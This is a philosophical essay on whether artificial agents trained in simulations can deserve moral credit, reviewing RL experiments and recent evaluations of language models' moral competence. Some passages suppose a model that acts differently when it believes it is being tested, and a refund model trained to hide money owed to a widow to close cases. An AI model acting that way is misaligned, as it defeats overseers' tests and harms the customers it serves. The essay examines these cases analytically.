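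A lack of understanding seems to affect praise less than blame. We think a toddler is kind when she comforts her brother, but we don't seriously blame her when she snatches his toy. So praise may be easier to earn than blame in this respect, even though the desire it requires is harder to have. But our judgments about praise may be less trustworthy. Tal and Tierney quote Susan Wolf's suggestion that our intuitions about praise are less developed because undeserved praise is usually a harmless mistake, whereas undeserved blame is an injustice. Perhaps we praise toddlers mainly because it does no harm and may encourage them.

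Altehenger and colleagues would instead ask whether the machine could easily have had the missing desire. This test leads to odd results. Two taxis with identical software might run people over in identical circumstances. One company had a tested method for making its taxis value human life but decided at the last minute not to install it. The other company had no such method. Only the first company's taxi could easily have had the desire, so only that taxi would be blameworthy, although the two are exactly alike. The test also fits badly with what Altehenger and colleagues say about psychopaths. In reply to the worry that Travis might be one, they point out that many philosophers think psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. But if a psychopath's brain makes him incapable of concern for others, then on this test he should escape blame for the same reason a dog does.

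A better test might be whether the agent can represent what it fails to care about. A careless driver who doesn't notice a pedestrian can still be indifferent to her, because he knows what pedestrians are and would have looked if he had cared. A wasp can't be indifferent to a child's pain, because it can't represent it. On this test, a taxi that represents the man only as an obstacle can't be morally assessed, but one that predicts how badly he will be hurt, and uses the prediction only to estimate the cost of cleaning the car, is indifferent. A language model that controlled a taxi might be able to describe the man's injuries and explain why running him over would be wrong. If those representations were available to it when it chose to drive on to save time, it would be hard to dismiss "indifferent" as a metaphor.

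## Actions in virtual environments that affect no one

Suppose engineers train a taxi's software entirely in a simulated city, where it brakes for thousands of simulated pedestrians. Then the company installs the software in a real taxi, and it brakes for a real woman. The software seems to deserve no credit for sparing the simulated pedestrians, because there was nobody to hurt. It may seem to deserve none for sparing the woman either, because it is only repeating what it learned to do when nobody could be hurt.

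We can set these doubts out as a single argument. This version is a reconstruction and doesn't come from any one philosopher:

1. Only an action with moral significance can have moral worth.
2. If an agent's actions affect no one, they have no moral significance.
3. So nothing an agent does in a virtual environment that affects no one has moral worth.
4. An agent that has learned only in such an environment has never met a moral reason, so its goals are not about the things that give us moral reasons.
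5. So if it later helps real people, it does not help them for moral reasons.

Even if the taxi earned no credit in the simulated city, it could still deserve some on real streets. A surgeon earns no credit for saving a training dummy, but practicing on dummies doesn't reduce the credit she deserves for saving a patient. Extending the argument to machines that act among people requires showing that agents trained in simulations have the wrong goals, not just that their training affected no one.

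### Rescues that save no one

Isserow uses "right" broadly, so that actions beyond the call of duty can have moral worth too. But she excludes morally indifferent choices, such as whether to touch one's knees or one's elbows. She states this as a limit on her topic without arguing for it, but Arpaly's view gives a reason for it. Arpaly holds that how much praise or blame people deserve depends substantially on the moral desirability of what they did, such as whether it was right or how grave a wrong it was. There is normally nothing morally desirable about touching one's elbows, so no one could do it for reasons that make it right.

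Cases in which someone wrongly believes that a lot is at stake are harder to judge. Suppose a woman walking home at dusk sees a child struggling in a river. She is a poor swimmer and the water is very cold, but she jumps in. The child turns out to be a projection that an artist installed under a bridge, so she put herself in danger when nobody needed rescuing.

Most of us would admire her, though philosophers would describe what she deserves differently. Isserow reports that, on the orthodox view, only objectively right actions can have moral worth. Given all the facts, the jump was pointless and dangerous, so it probably has none on this view. Markovits and some others allow that an objectively wrong action can have moral worth if, roughly, the agent had noble motives and formed her beliefs responsibly. The woman meets both conditions, since nobody expects a drowning child to be a projection.

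Even the orthodox view leaves room for praising her. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), Johnson King says that, beyond what makes them good, people can earn "extra credit" when their concern and effort lead them to do or bring about good things deliberately. She treats moral worth as a special case of this. On this view, the woman would deserve praise for her concern and effort but not the extra credit for a rescue. In *Moral praise and moral performance*, Lillehammer (2025) counts the consequences of people's actions as part of their moral performance, along with their attitudes and intentions. On that approach, there is more to assess when a real child reaches the bank, although the swimmer may have been no braver.

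Rescuing real people can also be wrong yet praiseworthy. In *Impermissible yet Praiseworthy*, Pummer (2021) argues that saving fewer strangers instead of more, at great personal sacrifice, can be wrong and still more praiseworthy than permissibly saving no one. If he is right, the woman may deserve praise even though, given all the facts, she shouldn't have jumped.

So an agent can deserve some moral credit when nothing is actually at stake, provided that it reasonably believes something is. We admire the woman because of what she thought would happen to the child if she stayed on the bank, even though she was mistaken about what was in the river. The system that learned to pull a figure out of the water on a grid also goes to the rescue of someone who isn't there, but it has no such belief. It correctly represents a figure on a certain square, but it doesn't believe that the figure will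 die if left there, because it has no concept of death.

The woman and the system would also respond differently to the truth. If a passer-by shouts that the child is only a projection, the woman will turn round and swim back. The system can't learn anything comparable. If its designers marked some figures and stopped rewarding it for pulling those out, it would soon leave them alone. But it would have learned only that marked figures earn no reward, since the unmarked ones are no more real.

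A boy who rescues villagers in a video game isn't mistaken either. Unlike the grid system, he understands what it would mean for a villager to be in real danger. But he knows that these villagers aren't, so he deserves no credit for saving them. If someone put him in a perfect simulation without his knowledge, and he carried a stranger out of a burning house, he would deserve as much credit as the woman in the river. The same could be true of a machine that understood real danger and took a simulation for reality, so a virtual environment doesn't by itself rule out credit.

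### Who might be affected

Some virtual environments might contain characters that matter morally. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that even the RL agents of the time deserved a very small amount of moral consideration, though much less than animals do. He thinks sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many of the mental operations relevant to wellbeing a system performs and how complex they are. RL agents perform some of these operations in a simple form, since they learn from reward, as animal brains do.

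Tomasik gives the example of a robot that has sensors for light, temperature and energy, and receives more reward when each is higher. It works out which reward is furthest from its usual level and broadcasts that one to the rest of its program, which uses it to adjust the robot's behaviour. According to the global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The robot fits a rough outline of the theory, with unusually high rewards as pleasure and unusually low ones as pain. Tomasik thinks it would be marginally sentient even if it existed only in a virtual world with no display. Most people would say that it isn't sentient, especially in that case.

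If he is right, RL agents could sometimes help one another in simulations. But many of the characters they seem to help are not RL agents. The trapped character in the door agent's grid, for example, learns nothing and receives no reward. The door agent is the only RL system in the grid, so if anything there has interests, it is the door agent. The case would be different if the trapped character were a second RL agent that received a penalty for every step it spent in its cell.

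Tomasik thinks sentience comes in degrees partly because evolution works in small steps. If sentience had appeared suddenly, two completely unconscious parents would at some point have had a child who grew up to be fully conscious. This is a good reason to expect gradual change, but it doesn't show that very simple systems have any sentience, because a gradual increase can start from zero.

Tomasik also recognizes that simple programs can meet a criterion for consciousness trivially. Researchers test animals for self-awareness by putting a spot of dye on an animal's face and seeing whether it notices the spot in a mirror. An engineer could easily build a robot that touches its face whenever it detects dye there. Tomasik proposes using many criteria and treating a system that meets only a few as less conscious. But we might instead conclude that a robot that passes the mirror test this way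 has no self-awareness, in which case its success shouldn't count at all.

Consciousness might not be enough for the trapped character to have interests, either. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks what a system needs, apart from consciousness, for its experiences to feel good or bad. His initial idea is that such experiences represent things as good or bad, or as things to obtain or avoid. The character could receive a penalty at every step, and change its behaviour as a result, without ever representing its cell as bad or as something to avoid.

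Suppose the character does suffer a little in its cell. Releasing it would then be slightly good, but the door agent would still earn no credit for it. The agent represents nothing about suffering and would open the door just the same if the character felt nothing. The agent is like a man who turns on his sprinkler to water the lawn and unknowingly saves a thirsty hedgehog.

Actions in a virtual environment can affect people outside it. A program that plays an online game against a lonely teenager can cheer him up or humiliate him. Make-believe can also wrong people. Hanna argues in *Pretending and Wrongdoing* that whether a pretence is wrong may depend on how an audience takes it as well as on the pretender's intentions. Broadcasting a simulated massacre to survivors of a real one might wrong them, even if its makers meant it as a tribute. The clearest case of an environment that affects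 no one is a simulated grid that runs overnight on a server, with no sentient characters and nobody watching.

Some people would say that even solitary play can be morally significant. Suppose a man plays a game alone in which he tortures characters he has made to look like his colleagues. Nobody finds out, and he treats his colleagues well. Many of us would still think that his game reflects badly on him. If so, an action can have moral significance without affecting anyone, because it expresses an attitude towards real people. The door agent has no attitudes towards anyone outside its grid, so this exception doesn't apply to it.

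Research on machine ethics often treats simulated choices as moral ones from the start. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) formalizes morality as expressed through choices in an environment, whether physical or simulated. This makes it easier to compare how different systems behave. But a simulated choice can model a moral choice without being one, just as a war game can model a battle without killing anyone.

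BridgeWorld, a simulation for studying artificial virtue, shows how easily moral language can overstate what happens. Its agents face a tragedy of the commons, in which individuals pursuing their own interests ruin a resource they all need. To prosper, the agents must balance cooperation against self-interest. Each agent has several small neural networks called virtues. Another network classifies the agent's situation and passes it to the virtue that seems appropriate, which then selects an action. If the action increases the agent's "eudaimonia", a Greek word for flourishing, a learning system can reinforce that virtue. The agents learn to handle problems of cooperation, and their creator credits them with moral character.

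Suppose we renamed BridgeWorld's virtues "module 1" and "module 2" and called eudaimonia "the score". The agents would behave exactly as before, but we would be much less tempted to call them generous or brave. If we called a nurse's compassion "module 1", she would still go to a patient because he is frightened. Knoks and Slavkovik describe RL agents as rational only in the narrow sense that they are efficient at achieving specified goals. That description seems to fit BridgeWorld's agents, whatever their specified goal is called.

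However, an agent can learn a virtue by being rewarded and still have that virtue. A girl may first share her sweets because her parents praise her for it, and later share them because her brother has none. Her case differs from BridgeWorld because her brother was always there, and she could come to notice what he wanted. Virtue ethicists often compare becoming virtuous with learning the piano. A pianist who practises alone still plays real music, but an agent that practises generosity where nobody can receive anything is more like someone practising on a table top, who may train her fingers well but won't learn what the notes sound like.

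### Whether a score can stand for someone's welfare

Suppose designers give every character in a game a health score and reward an agent whenever another character's score rises. The agent learns to bring food to characters with low scores. It now acts on an internal state that tracks how another character is doing. The agent may have something close to partial good will if that state represents the character's welfare, but not if it represents only a score.

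A hospital robot could at least discover that pain charts sometimes mislead, but an agent in the game couldn't make the same discovery about health scores. A character with a score of 90 can't be doing worse than the score indicates, because the score is all there is to its condition.

Designers could add part of what is missing by giving each character a hidden condition and a visible health bar that is sometimes wrong, and rewarding the agent only when the hidden condition improves. The agent might learn to ignore a full bar when the character is limping. It would then have learned that how someone seems can differ from how they are, which is part of understanding welfare. But the hidden condition is still only a number, and a low value isn't bad for anyone.

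Philosophers disagree about what determines the content of a state like this one. Butlin draws on the view, held by Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Nicholas Shea among others, that a history of selection or learning helps to determine what a state represents. If history alone determines this, our agent's state represents scores, because learning preserved the state for its effect on scores, and it never affected anyone's welfare. This is the best support for the claim that goals learned in a game can't be about anything that gives us moral reasons.

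But such a history may not be necessary. Suppose the human replica that formed by chance in a swamp climbs out, sees a child drowning and pulls her to safety. If its thoughts had no content until it had learned something, it couldn't have been trying to save her. That is hard to believe, since it would speak to her, check that she was breathing and look for her parents.

On another approach, a state represents something because it has a similar structure, as a map represents a town. This is more favourable to the game agent, perhaps too favourable, because a health score that falls with time and rises with food resembles the level in a petrol tank as well as hunger. A much richer model would exclude the petrol tank, for example by representing characters that avoid some things, seek others, get worse when nobody helps them and sometimes hide their condition. But structure alone would not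 determine whether the model was about people or simulated people, because designers make good simulations by copying the structure of what they simulate.

A third possibility is that a state's content depends on what the system can do with it now. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, holds that having a concept means, roughly, being able to use it accurately and appropriately. She adds that simple uses may not be enough. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary, and someone with a moral concept should be able to apply it in the sophisticated ways humans do. The game agent would fail this test because it can act on "character 4 has a low score" but can't wonder whether character 4 is pretending or whether an operation would be worth the pain. But on this approach, an agent with a more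 flexible concept could have learned it in a game, as long as it could use the concept properly among people.

The same problem arises for an agent that wants to do what is right. Designers might label whatever a game rewards "right" and train an agent to pursue it under that label. Isserow says people get no credit for acting from a concern for rightness if their idea of rightness is a category mistake. They need at least a tacit understanding of what morality is, for example that it concerns what we owe to other people. An agent for which "right" meant only "worth 10 points" would be making something like a category mistake, although the mistake would really be its designers'.

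Children and pilots also learn in situations where nothing is at stake, but unlike the game agent, they already know about the real needs and dangers these situations imitate. A boy who feeds his teddy bear knows what it is to be hungry and pretends that the bear is hungry too. A pilot who practises landing with a burning engine in a flight simulator can't kill anyone by making a mistake, but she already knows that passengers could die in a real fire. If her engine later catches fire over the sea, she may use what she learned in the simulator to land the plane for the sake of her passengers.

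Suppose a man has spent his whole life in a flight simulator. Nobody has told him about aeroplanes or passengers, and he gets his meals for keeping certain needles steady. One night his keepers carry him asleep into a real cockpit, and in the morning he keeps the needles steady through a storm. He has saved two hundred people, but he deserves no credit for it. If someone opened the cabin door and explained who was sitting behind him, he could start flying for their sake without any more practice. He could do this because he knows from his own life what it is to be hurt or afraid, and the game agent has no such experience to draw on.

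A learner also doesn't have to affect anyone to learn about moral reasons. A teenager who reads a novel about a famine helps no one in it, since its characters never existed, but she may learn from it what hunger does to a family. Novels are about things that happen to people, and she can connect them with the rest of her life. So the claim that learning without real stakes can't produce goals about moral reasons is too general. It is plausible for a system that has learned only from a game. Such a system's states fail the tests of history and use, and they pass the test of structure only in a way that doesn't help. The claim is much less plausible for a system that has other sources of information about people.

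### Moving the agent among people

No amount of practice in the same game would help the game agent deserve credit. Practice would make it better at raising scores, but it couldn't learn from the game that a score can stand for how someone is doing. It would need a different environment, in which things could go well or badly for someone and the agent could find this out, and some way to represent what it found.

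Suppose engineers take the system that pulls figures out of simulated water and use it to control a robot beside a real lake. They connect the robot's camera so that the system registers anything shaped like a person in water as the figure from the simulation. The robot then pulls out a drowning girl. There is now a real person to save, and saving her is right. But what moves the robot to act has not changed, so it is in the same position as the man in the cockpit.

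We can see this from what it would do with a mannequin in the lake. Suppose the robot values any rescue at 1 and each step after the first still reduces the value of a reward by a factor of 0.9. It can complete the rescue of the mannequin on step 2 or that of the girl on step 4, but it doesn't have time for both:

mannequin = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

girl = 0.9³ × 1 ≈ 0.73

The robot saves the mannequin. Its engineers could correct this by training it until it valued rescuing a child at 1.3, since 0.73 × 1.3 is about 0.95. It would then save the girl, but it would still value rescuing a mannequin. If the girl were two steps further away, her rescue would be worth about 0.77, and the robot would save the mannequin instead.

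Training the robot to value mannequins at zero would be better, but the robot still might not learn why people are worth rescuing. It might drag out a man who was happily floating on his back. To learn the difference, it would need to encounter swimmers who were in trouble and swimmers who weren't, and find out what happened to them afterwards. Some would cough and thank it, and others would complain. If this evidence changed how it treated new swimmers, its internal state might gradually come to represent people in danger instead of figures in water.

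The robot may come to rescue swimmers for their own sake only gradually, with no one rescue that counts as the first. On Butlin's account, RL systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do. The content of their goals could change gradually too. In the first week, the robot's history with figures on a grid might best explain a rescue, while a year later the best explanation might be what it has learned about drowning. New learning could also damage skills the robot already has. Butlin mentions that DQN, the system that plays Atari games, loses its ability to play one game when its engineers train it on another. A robot trained in the same way might become more careful about whom to rescue but lose the ability to pull swimmers to safety.

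Experience with real people can give an agent the chance to learn what matters to them, but it doesn't guarantee good motives either. If the engineers watch every rescue and reward the robot whenever they approve, it may learn that people need air but use this only to predict what the engineers will like. Kant's grocer has dealt with real customers all his life, yet he is honest with them only because it is good for business.

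Unlike an agent trained only in a virtual environment, a language model has learned from the writing of people who had lost parents, broken promises and waited in hospitals, and who described what it was like and what would have helped. To predict their words, the model probably needs internal states that track such things. If a state's history determines its content, these states are at least indirectly connected to real people, because training preserved them for predicting what people wrote about their lives. If a state's use determines its content, the case that they represent such things is stronger still, because a model can apply words like "pain" and "fair" to cases it has never seen.

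These states would not by themselves give the model goals, but Butlin thinks the ability to predict is an important step towards agency. He imagines a chatbot that can predict how a user would respond to different remarks. If it could also evaluate the conversations that might follow, it could choose its remarks for their effects. Training on simulated tasks can teach it to evaluate them, but a lack of real stakes could still do harm at this stage.

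Suppose developers train the model to handle refunds for simulated customers and reward it for each case it closes. One customer is a widow who doesn't know that the company owes her money, and the quickest way to close her case is not to tell her. The model may represent her situation very well, because its training data included thousands of accounts of poverty and bereavement. But if training rewards it for not telling her, it may learn to use this information only to predict whether she will complain. It would then have more information about her needs than the rescue robot has about anyone's, but it would care about them no more than the robot does.

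Such a model would already know what money means to a widow, but it would need training in which that knowledge affected its choices, with situations where the customer's interests conflicted with the reward for closing the case. The widow could still be simulated. If the model treated her as a real customer and told her about the money because she needed it, it would be like the woman who jumped into the river. If it knew that she was simulated, it would be more like the pilot, practising what it would do for someone else.

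The argument from absent stakes succeeds against the robot on its first day at the lake, but it doesn't apply in the same form to the language model. Training in simulations may have given the model the wrong goals, but lack of exposure to the right ones would not be the reason.

### When the agent thinks it is a test

A system that can think about real stakes can also doubt that a particular situation is real. Suppose a language model runs the monitoring service for an old man who lives alone. One night it receives a report that he has fallen, and concludes from the odd wording that its developers are testing it. It calls an ambulance because that would be the correct response in a test. In fact the man is on the floor with a broken hip, and the ambulance saves him.

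The model did the right thing, but it doesn't deserve credit for helping the patient, since it didn't think there was anyone to help. It is like a lifeguard who pulls a boy out of a pool thinking the boy is a dummy in a drill. The lifeguard may still deserve some credit for taking the drill seriously, if he does so for the sake of swimmers he may one day have to save. The model might deserve similar credit if it wanted its developers to know how it would treat a real patient. If it only wanted to pass the test, it would deserve none.

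A model is often unsure whether it is being tested, but it can still earn credit for helping in case the situation is real. Suppose it thinks the man has a 1 in 20 chance of being real, and that calling an ambulance for nobody does a small amount of harm, which we can set at 1. If it calls because of that chance, it must give his rescue a weight of at least 20, since 20 × 1/20 = 1. Someone who wades into a river after a shape that is probably a log may care more about drowning people than someone who goes in only when she can see a face. Similarly, a model that helps despite suspecting a test may deserve more credit than one that never doubted the man was real.

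A model that is certain it is being tested may also decide to do nothing. If no one is there, and the model has good grounds for thinking so, we can infer little from its inaction about how much it cares, just as a player who lets a villager die in a game need not be callous. But the model's belief would not excuse it if it were more willing to believe it was being tested when helping would be burdensome. Similarly, a man who hears shouting from a lake on a cold evening may tell himself that it is only teenagers playing, because he doesn't want to get wet.

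## Tests of whether an artificial agent acts well for the right reason

People can lie about why they helped someone, or not know, and an agent in a grid can't report its reasons at all. Researchers can still change what an agent gives up or gains by helping and see whether it still helps. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) increased what three small reinforcement learning agents had to give up to help. This is early work in a single virtual environment, but it examined the motive for helping, whereas most tests of language models concern moral judgment.

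### Raising the cost of help

Mao and colleagues start with the example of a man who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. To find out whether he cares about the charity's work, we could send the date to work elsewhere or make his shifts longer. If he goes home once the date leaves, while another volunteer stays with nobody watching, the other volunteer seems to have the better motive.

Psychologists study animals in a similar way. An animal may have to respond 2 times for one reward, then 4, 8, 16 and 32 times for the rewards that follow, until it gives up. How long it persists indicates how much it wants the reward. Developmental psychologists have also tested whether toddlers will leave a fun toy to fetch something for an adult, and Mao and colleagues modelled their environment on those studies.

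The environment contains a tall agent, a short agent, and red and yellow fruit growing on trees and shrubs. The tall agent can reach and digest all the fruit but can't tell the colours apart. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It can't reach fruit on trees or tell trees from shrubs, and only 30 per cent of its attempts to pick from a shrub succeed. The researchers counted it as help when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, and the tall agent then picked it and dropped it for the short agent to eat.

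To make helping a greater sacrifice, the researchers put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow. The tall agent can't eat while crossing it, so the wider the desert, the more food the agent gives up to help. The desert's width varied from 0 to 15 in training. In the tests it went up to 20 and included intermediate widths that the agents had never encountered. The researchers did not adjust the agents' networks during the tests, but each agent had a memory that let it adapt to the desert it faced.

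The tall agent learned from this reward:

r′ₜ = rₜ − β × max(Tₜ − Sₜ, 0)

Here rₜ is the reward the tall agent gets from eating at step t, and r′ₜ is the reward used in training. Tₜ and Sₜ are running totals of the tall and short agents' recent rewards. The tall agent's total is Tₜ = λTₜ₋₁ + rₜ, with λ set at 0.975, so each step shrinks the old total by 2.5 per cent and adds the new reward. The short agent's total works the same way. The expression max(Tₜ − Sₜ, 0) is the tall agent's lead, or zero if it has none, and β sets how much that lead reduces its training reward. The subtracted term represents what economists call advantageous inequity aversion, a dislike of having more than others.

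If the tall agent's total is 10 and the short agent's is 2, the tall agent loses 6 at that step with a β of 0.75, 4 with a β of 0.5, and 2 with a β of 0.25. If the short agent then eats a fruit, the tall agent's lead shrinks, so it loses less at that step and for many steps afterwards.

Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, A, B and C, with values of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively. As the desert widened, A consistently helped more than B, and C stopped helping once it required a sacrifice.

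They propose two criteria for judging that one agent behaves more morally than another. The more moral agent should be less sensitive to how much it must give up when it does something morally relevant, such as helping. It should also adjust normally to how much it must give up when it does something morally neutral. Without the second criterion, a volunteer who could never bring himself to stop anything he had started would seem exceptionally moral.

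The experiment tested only the first criterion, so the researchers draw no conclusion about the moral cognition of their agents, which may have kept helping because their behaviour was generally inflexible. They also think it unlikely that the agents would understand the difference, or act differently, if someone removed the short agent, which would make everything the tall agent did morally neutral. This is a bigger problem than the missing measurement, because if the tall agent would keep dropping yellow fruit with nobody there to eat it, another agent's hunger was not its reason for helping.

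### What persistence measures

The researchers chose the three values of β and found that persistence rose with them. This is some evidence that their method detects how heavily something counts in an agent's choices, although they trained only one agent at each value. The result doesn't show what that something is. If they had rewarded the tall agent for keeping a lamp lit on the far side of the desert, a larger reward would presumably have sent it across wider deserts too.

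A test of how much an agent will give up to help can even favour the wrong agent. As we raise the value of the fruit on the direct route, the door agent, which values the trapped character's release, stops helping at about 11.1. The gate agent, which helps only to reach more fruit, continues until about 14.6. The gate agent therefore behaves more morally by the first criterion. The second criterion wouldn't correct the ranking, because both agents would drop a neutral activity as soon as it stopped being worthwhile.

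Removing the gain reveals more about an agent's motive than raising the cost. If the gate rusts shut, a model-based gate agent walks straight to the fruit, while the door agent still frees the character. In the volunteer example, this corresponds to sending the date away rather than lengthening the shifts. Mao and colleagues describe both methods for the volunteer but varied only the cost for their agents. Their environment had no obvious gain to remove, since the tall agent doesn't need the short one for anything.

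But the tall agent may still not want what is good for the short agent. The penalty depends only on its lead, which it can reduce by eating less as well as by helping. Suppose it is ahead, with a β of 0.75, and eats a fruit worth 1. It gains 1 but loses 0.75 because its lead grows by 1, so its net gain at that step is 0.25. At the next step, its lead is still 0.975 larger than it would have been, so it loses about another 0.73. After two steps, it is worse off than if it had left the fruit alone. And if neither agent had found any food, the tall agent would have no lead, so the penalty would give it no reason to help a starving companion.

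Arpaly and Schroeder count a desire to distribute goods equally as partial good will, so someone who truly disliked having more than others could earn some credit for sharing. The tall agent could have learned something like that dislike, or it could have learned to want a smaller difference between two scores. Adding more desert would not show which it had learned.

Persistence is more useful as a test once we know that an agent's motive is good. Arpaly treats how much it takes to stop someone as one sign of how much they care. So if A and B both helped because the short agent was hungry, A would deserve more praise for being more persistent. But more persistence isn't always better. A tall agent that left one short agent starving right beside it and crossed the desert to feed another would be insensitive to a need that should have stopped it.

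### Moral performance and moral competence

A language model usually sacrifices nothing by giving good moral advice, so there is no sacrifice for a test to increase. Researchers have mostly asked how well such models make moral judgments. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that many tests measure only moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and not moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

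Two models might both advise a user to return a lost wallet. One takes into account that the wallet belongs to someone who needs it. The other has learned that the advice about found wallets is nearly always to return them. They perform equally well until a user finds her own wallet in the coat of the man who stole it, and the second model might tell her to give it back to him.

Haas and colleagues call this kind of difficulty the facsimile problem. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) explain in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* that a model can copy the appearance of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments behind it. Language models are especially good at this because their training text contains so much moral argument. A famous dilemma may appear in that text hundreds of times, along with what philosophers have written about it.

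Fluent text also makes it hard for people to judge whether an artificial agent acts for the right reason. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* for perceiving a mind in language that resembles human language, much as people see faces in clouds. They add that a model's improved performance could strengthen this illusion rather than justify the perception of a mind.

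Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory tests. The wallet in the thief's coat is a simple adversarial case, because it keeps the familiar words but changes the morally relevant facts. A confirmatory case could describe a lost wallet in unfamiliar words to check that the advice stays the same. Haas and colleagues also point out that moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, and that a model with users all over the world must handle moral disagreement. So a test can't compare every answer with one correct verdict.

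They want competence mainly for practical reasons. In a passage that the University of Alabama at Birmingham quotes from the paper, they argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform well at scale. That evidence matters if a hospital wants a model to help decide who gets an organ. Competence matters for moral credit for a different reason, because an agent can perform faultlessly, as Kant's grocer does, without deserving credit.

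### Finding what matters in a story

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus on whether models match human judgments. The three had already tried a harder test with two colleagues in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), which compares a model that predicts moral verdicts with a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions. No one would call that system good at mathematics, because it would reproduce people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

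Researchers asked six language models and 22 members of the public to analyse short moral stories. Each had to pick out the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else it would help to know. The researchers chose the best human answer to each story. Other members of the public then read pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks, but were not asked for a verdict of their own.

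The first experiment used 12 stories from published research and 590 assessors. Four of the models did significantly better than the human answers at identifying relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any task. GPT-4o had the largest advantage in identifying features, with a log-odds coefficient of 0.33, which means that assessors would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time.

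But published stories make the moral issue easier to spot. Their writers leave out irrelevant details, use words like "steal" and "lie", and end with an explicit choice. The stories may also have been in the models' training data. For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 stories from an unpublished collection, removed the morally loaded words and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new assessors.

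Three models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a coefficient of −0.35, so assessors would prefer its answer only about 41 per cent of the time. The coefficients for Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model were −0.21 and −0.14. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighting the features, but none of the models differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching conclusions.

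These differences are real but modest, and the comparison slightly favoured people, because the researchers took each model's first answer but picked the best human one. The philosophers did no better than the public on any task. They may have no special skill with everyday problems, or the assessors may have failed to recognize it, in which case the assessors' preferences are also weaker evidence about the models. Still, if a model does well when a story highlights what matters and less well when it doesn't, part of its earlier success seems to come from how the story was written.

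One of the same researchers, Seth Lazar, later helped to defend the models. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark of 1,000 dilemmas. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench*, present it as a test of the process of moral reasoning and of its pluralism. For each published case, philosophers listed 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis. Leading models' analyses met only about 60 to 75 per cent of those criteria.

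Zhu and Lazar argue that the comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had to list considerations while the models had to write an essay. A good essay follows one line of thought and leaves things out. So they asked the models to write lists as well, and checked how much of each human list the model's list covered in 100 cases:

| Model | Share covered by its list | Score of its essay |
|---|---|---|
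| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |

In another 100 cases, chosen because the human lists seemed to contain many points that the models had missed, the models still had 2.26 times as many points of their own. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the human criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should be general enough for most good answers to meet it. When they rewrote those criteria, the average essay score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

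Part of that rise was predictable, since a more general criterion is easier to meet. Language models also rewrote the criteria. GPT-5.4 decided which ones were too specific and proposed new wording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it. But the original rule called for general criteria, so the low scores were partly due to flaws in the benchmark.

The lists are better evidence that a model knows what usually matters in a dilemma than that it is competent. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, covered more of the human lists than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, yet its essays scored far lower. A model trained on enough moral argument may acquire such knowledge fairly easily. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write excellent lists and still fail in messier situations where it must work out for itself what matters. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Kilov and colleagues. Zhu and Lazar also say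 their results don't settle whether models judge as they do for the right sort of reasons.

### Whether a model's verdicts fit together

A model that judges by what matters should give the same verdict when only the wording changes. Libert and colleagues tested this with nine models acting as software agents in three simulated jobs. In the first, the agent sells services to a confused elderly customer who has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost. In the second, it detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review before acting. In the third, it works for a financial firm and must either answer a customer's question about her data or send her to the online privacy policy.

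The researchers wrote five versions of each situation that differed only in wording, and raised the stakes in five steps. The upgrade, for instance, went from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They also wrote versions in which everyone affected, and everyone in authority, agreed on what to do. Each model made 10,500 decisions, and the researchers combined four measures into one score:

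C = ⁴√(S × M × D × P)

S is stability, which is high if rewording makes little difference. M is monotonicity, which is high if the model's choices move in one direction, or not at all, as the stakes rise. D is decisiveness, which is low if the model chooses one option about half the time. P measures how often the model picks the option that everyone agrees on, and is 0 if the model does no better than chance. A 0 on any measure makes the whole score 0.

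No model did well throughout. Average scores ran from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, and success in one job did not predict success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 at the financial firm. Rewording alone changed how often a model took the same action by up to 99 percentage points, and for eight of the nine models it changed the rate by more than 50 points in at least one case.

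Low decisiveness is a minor fault in these cases. The researchers designed each dilemma so that both options were defensible, and someone who thinks two options equally good may reasonably pick either. Instability is more serious. If a model nearly always warns a customer under one wording of a dilemma and almost never does under another, its choice depends on the wording, so the customer's need can't be the whole reason for the warning.

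The score can also reward stubbornness. At the financial firm, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told customers what they wanted to know at every level of sensitivity, even after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said she would rather read the policy online. Its P was only 0.43, which means it chose correctly in about seven in ten of the clear cases. Yet its C was 0.81, the highest of any model in that job, because its other measures were close to 1. A model can be firm without being responsive to what matters, and Libert and colleagues warn that training models to raise this score might make them rigid.

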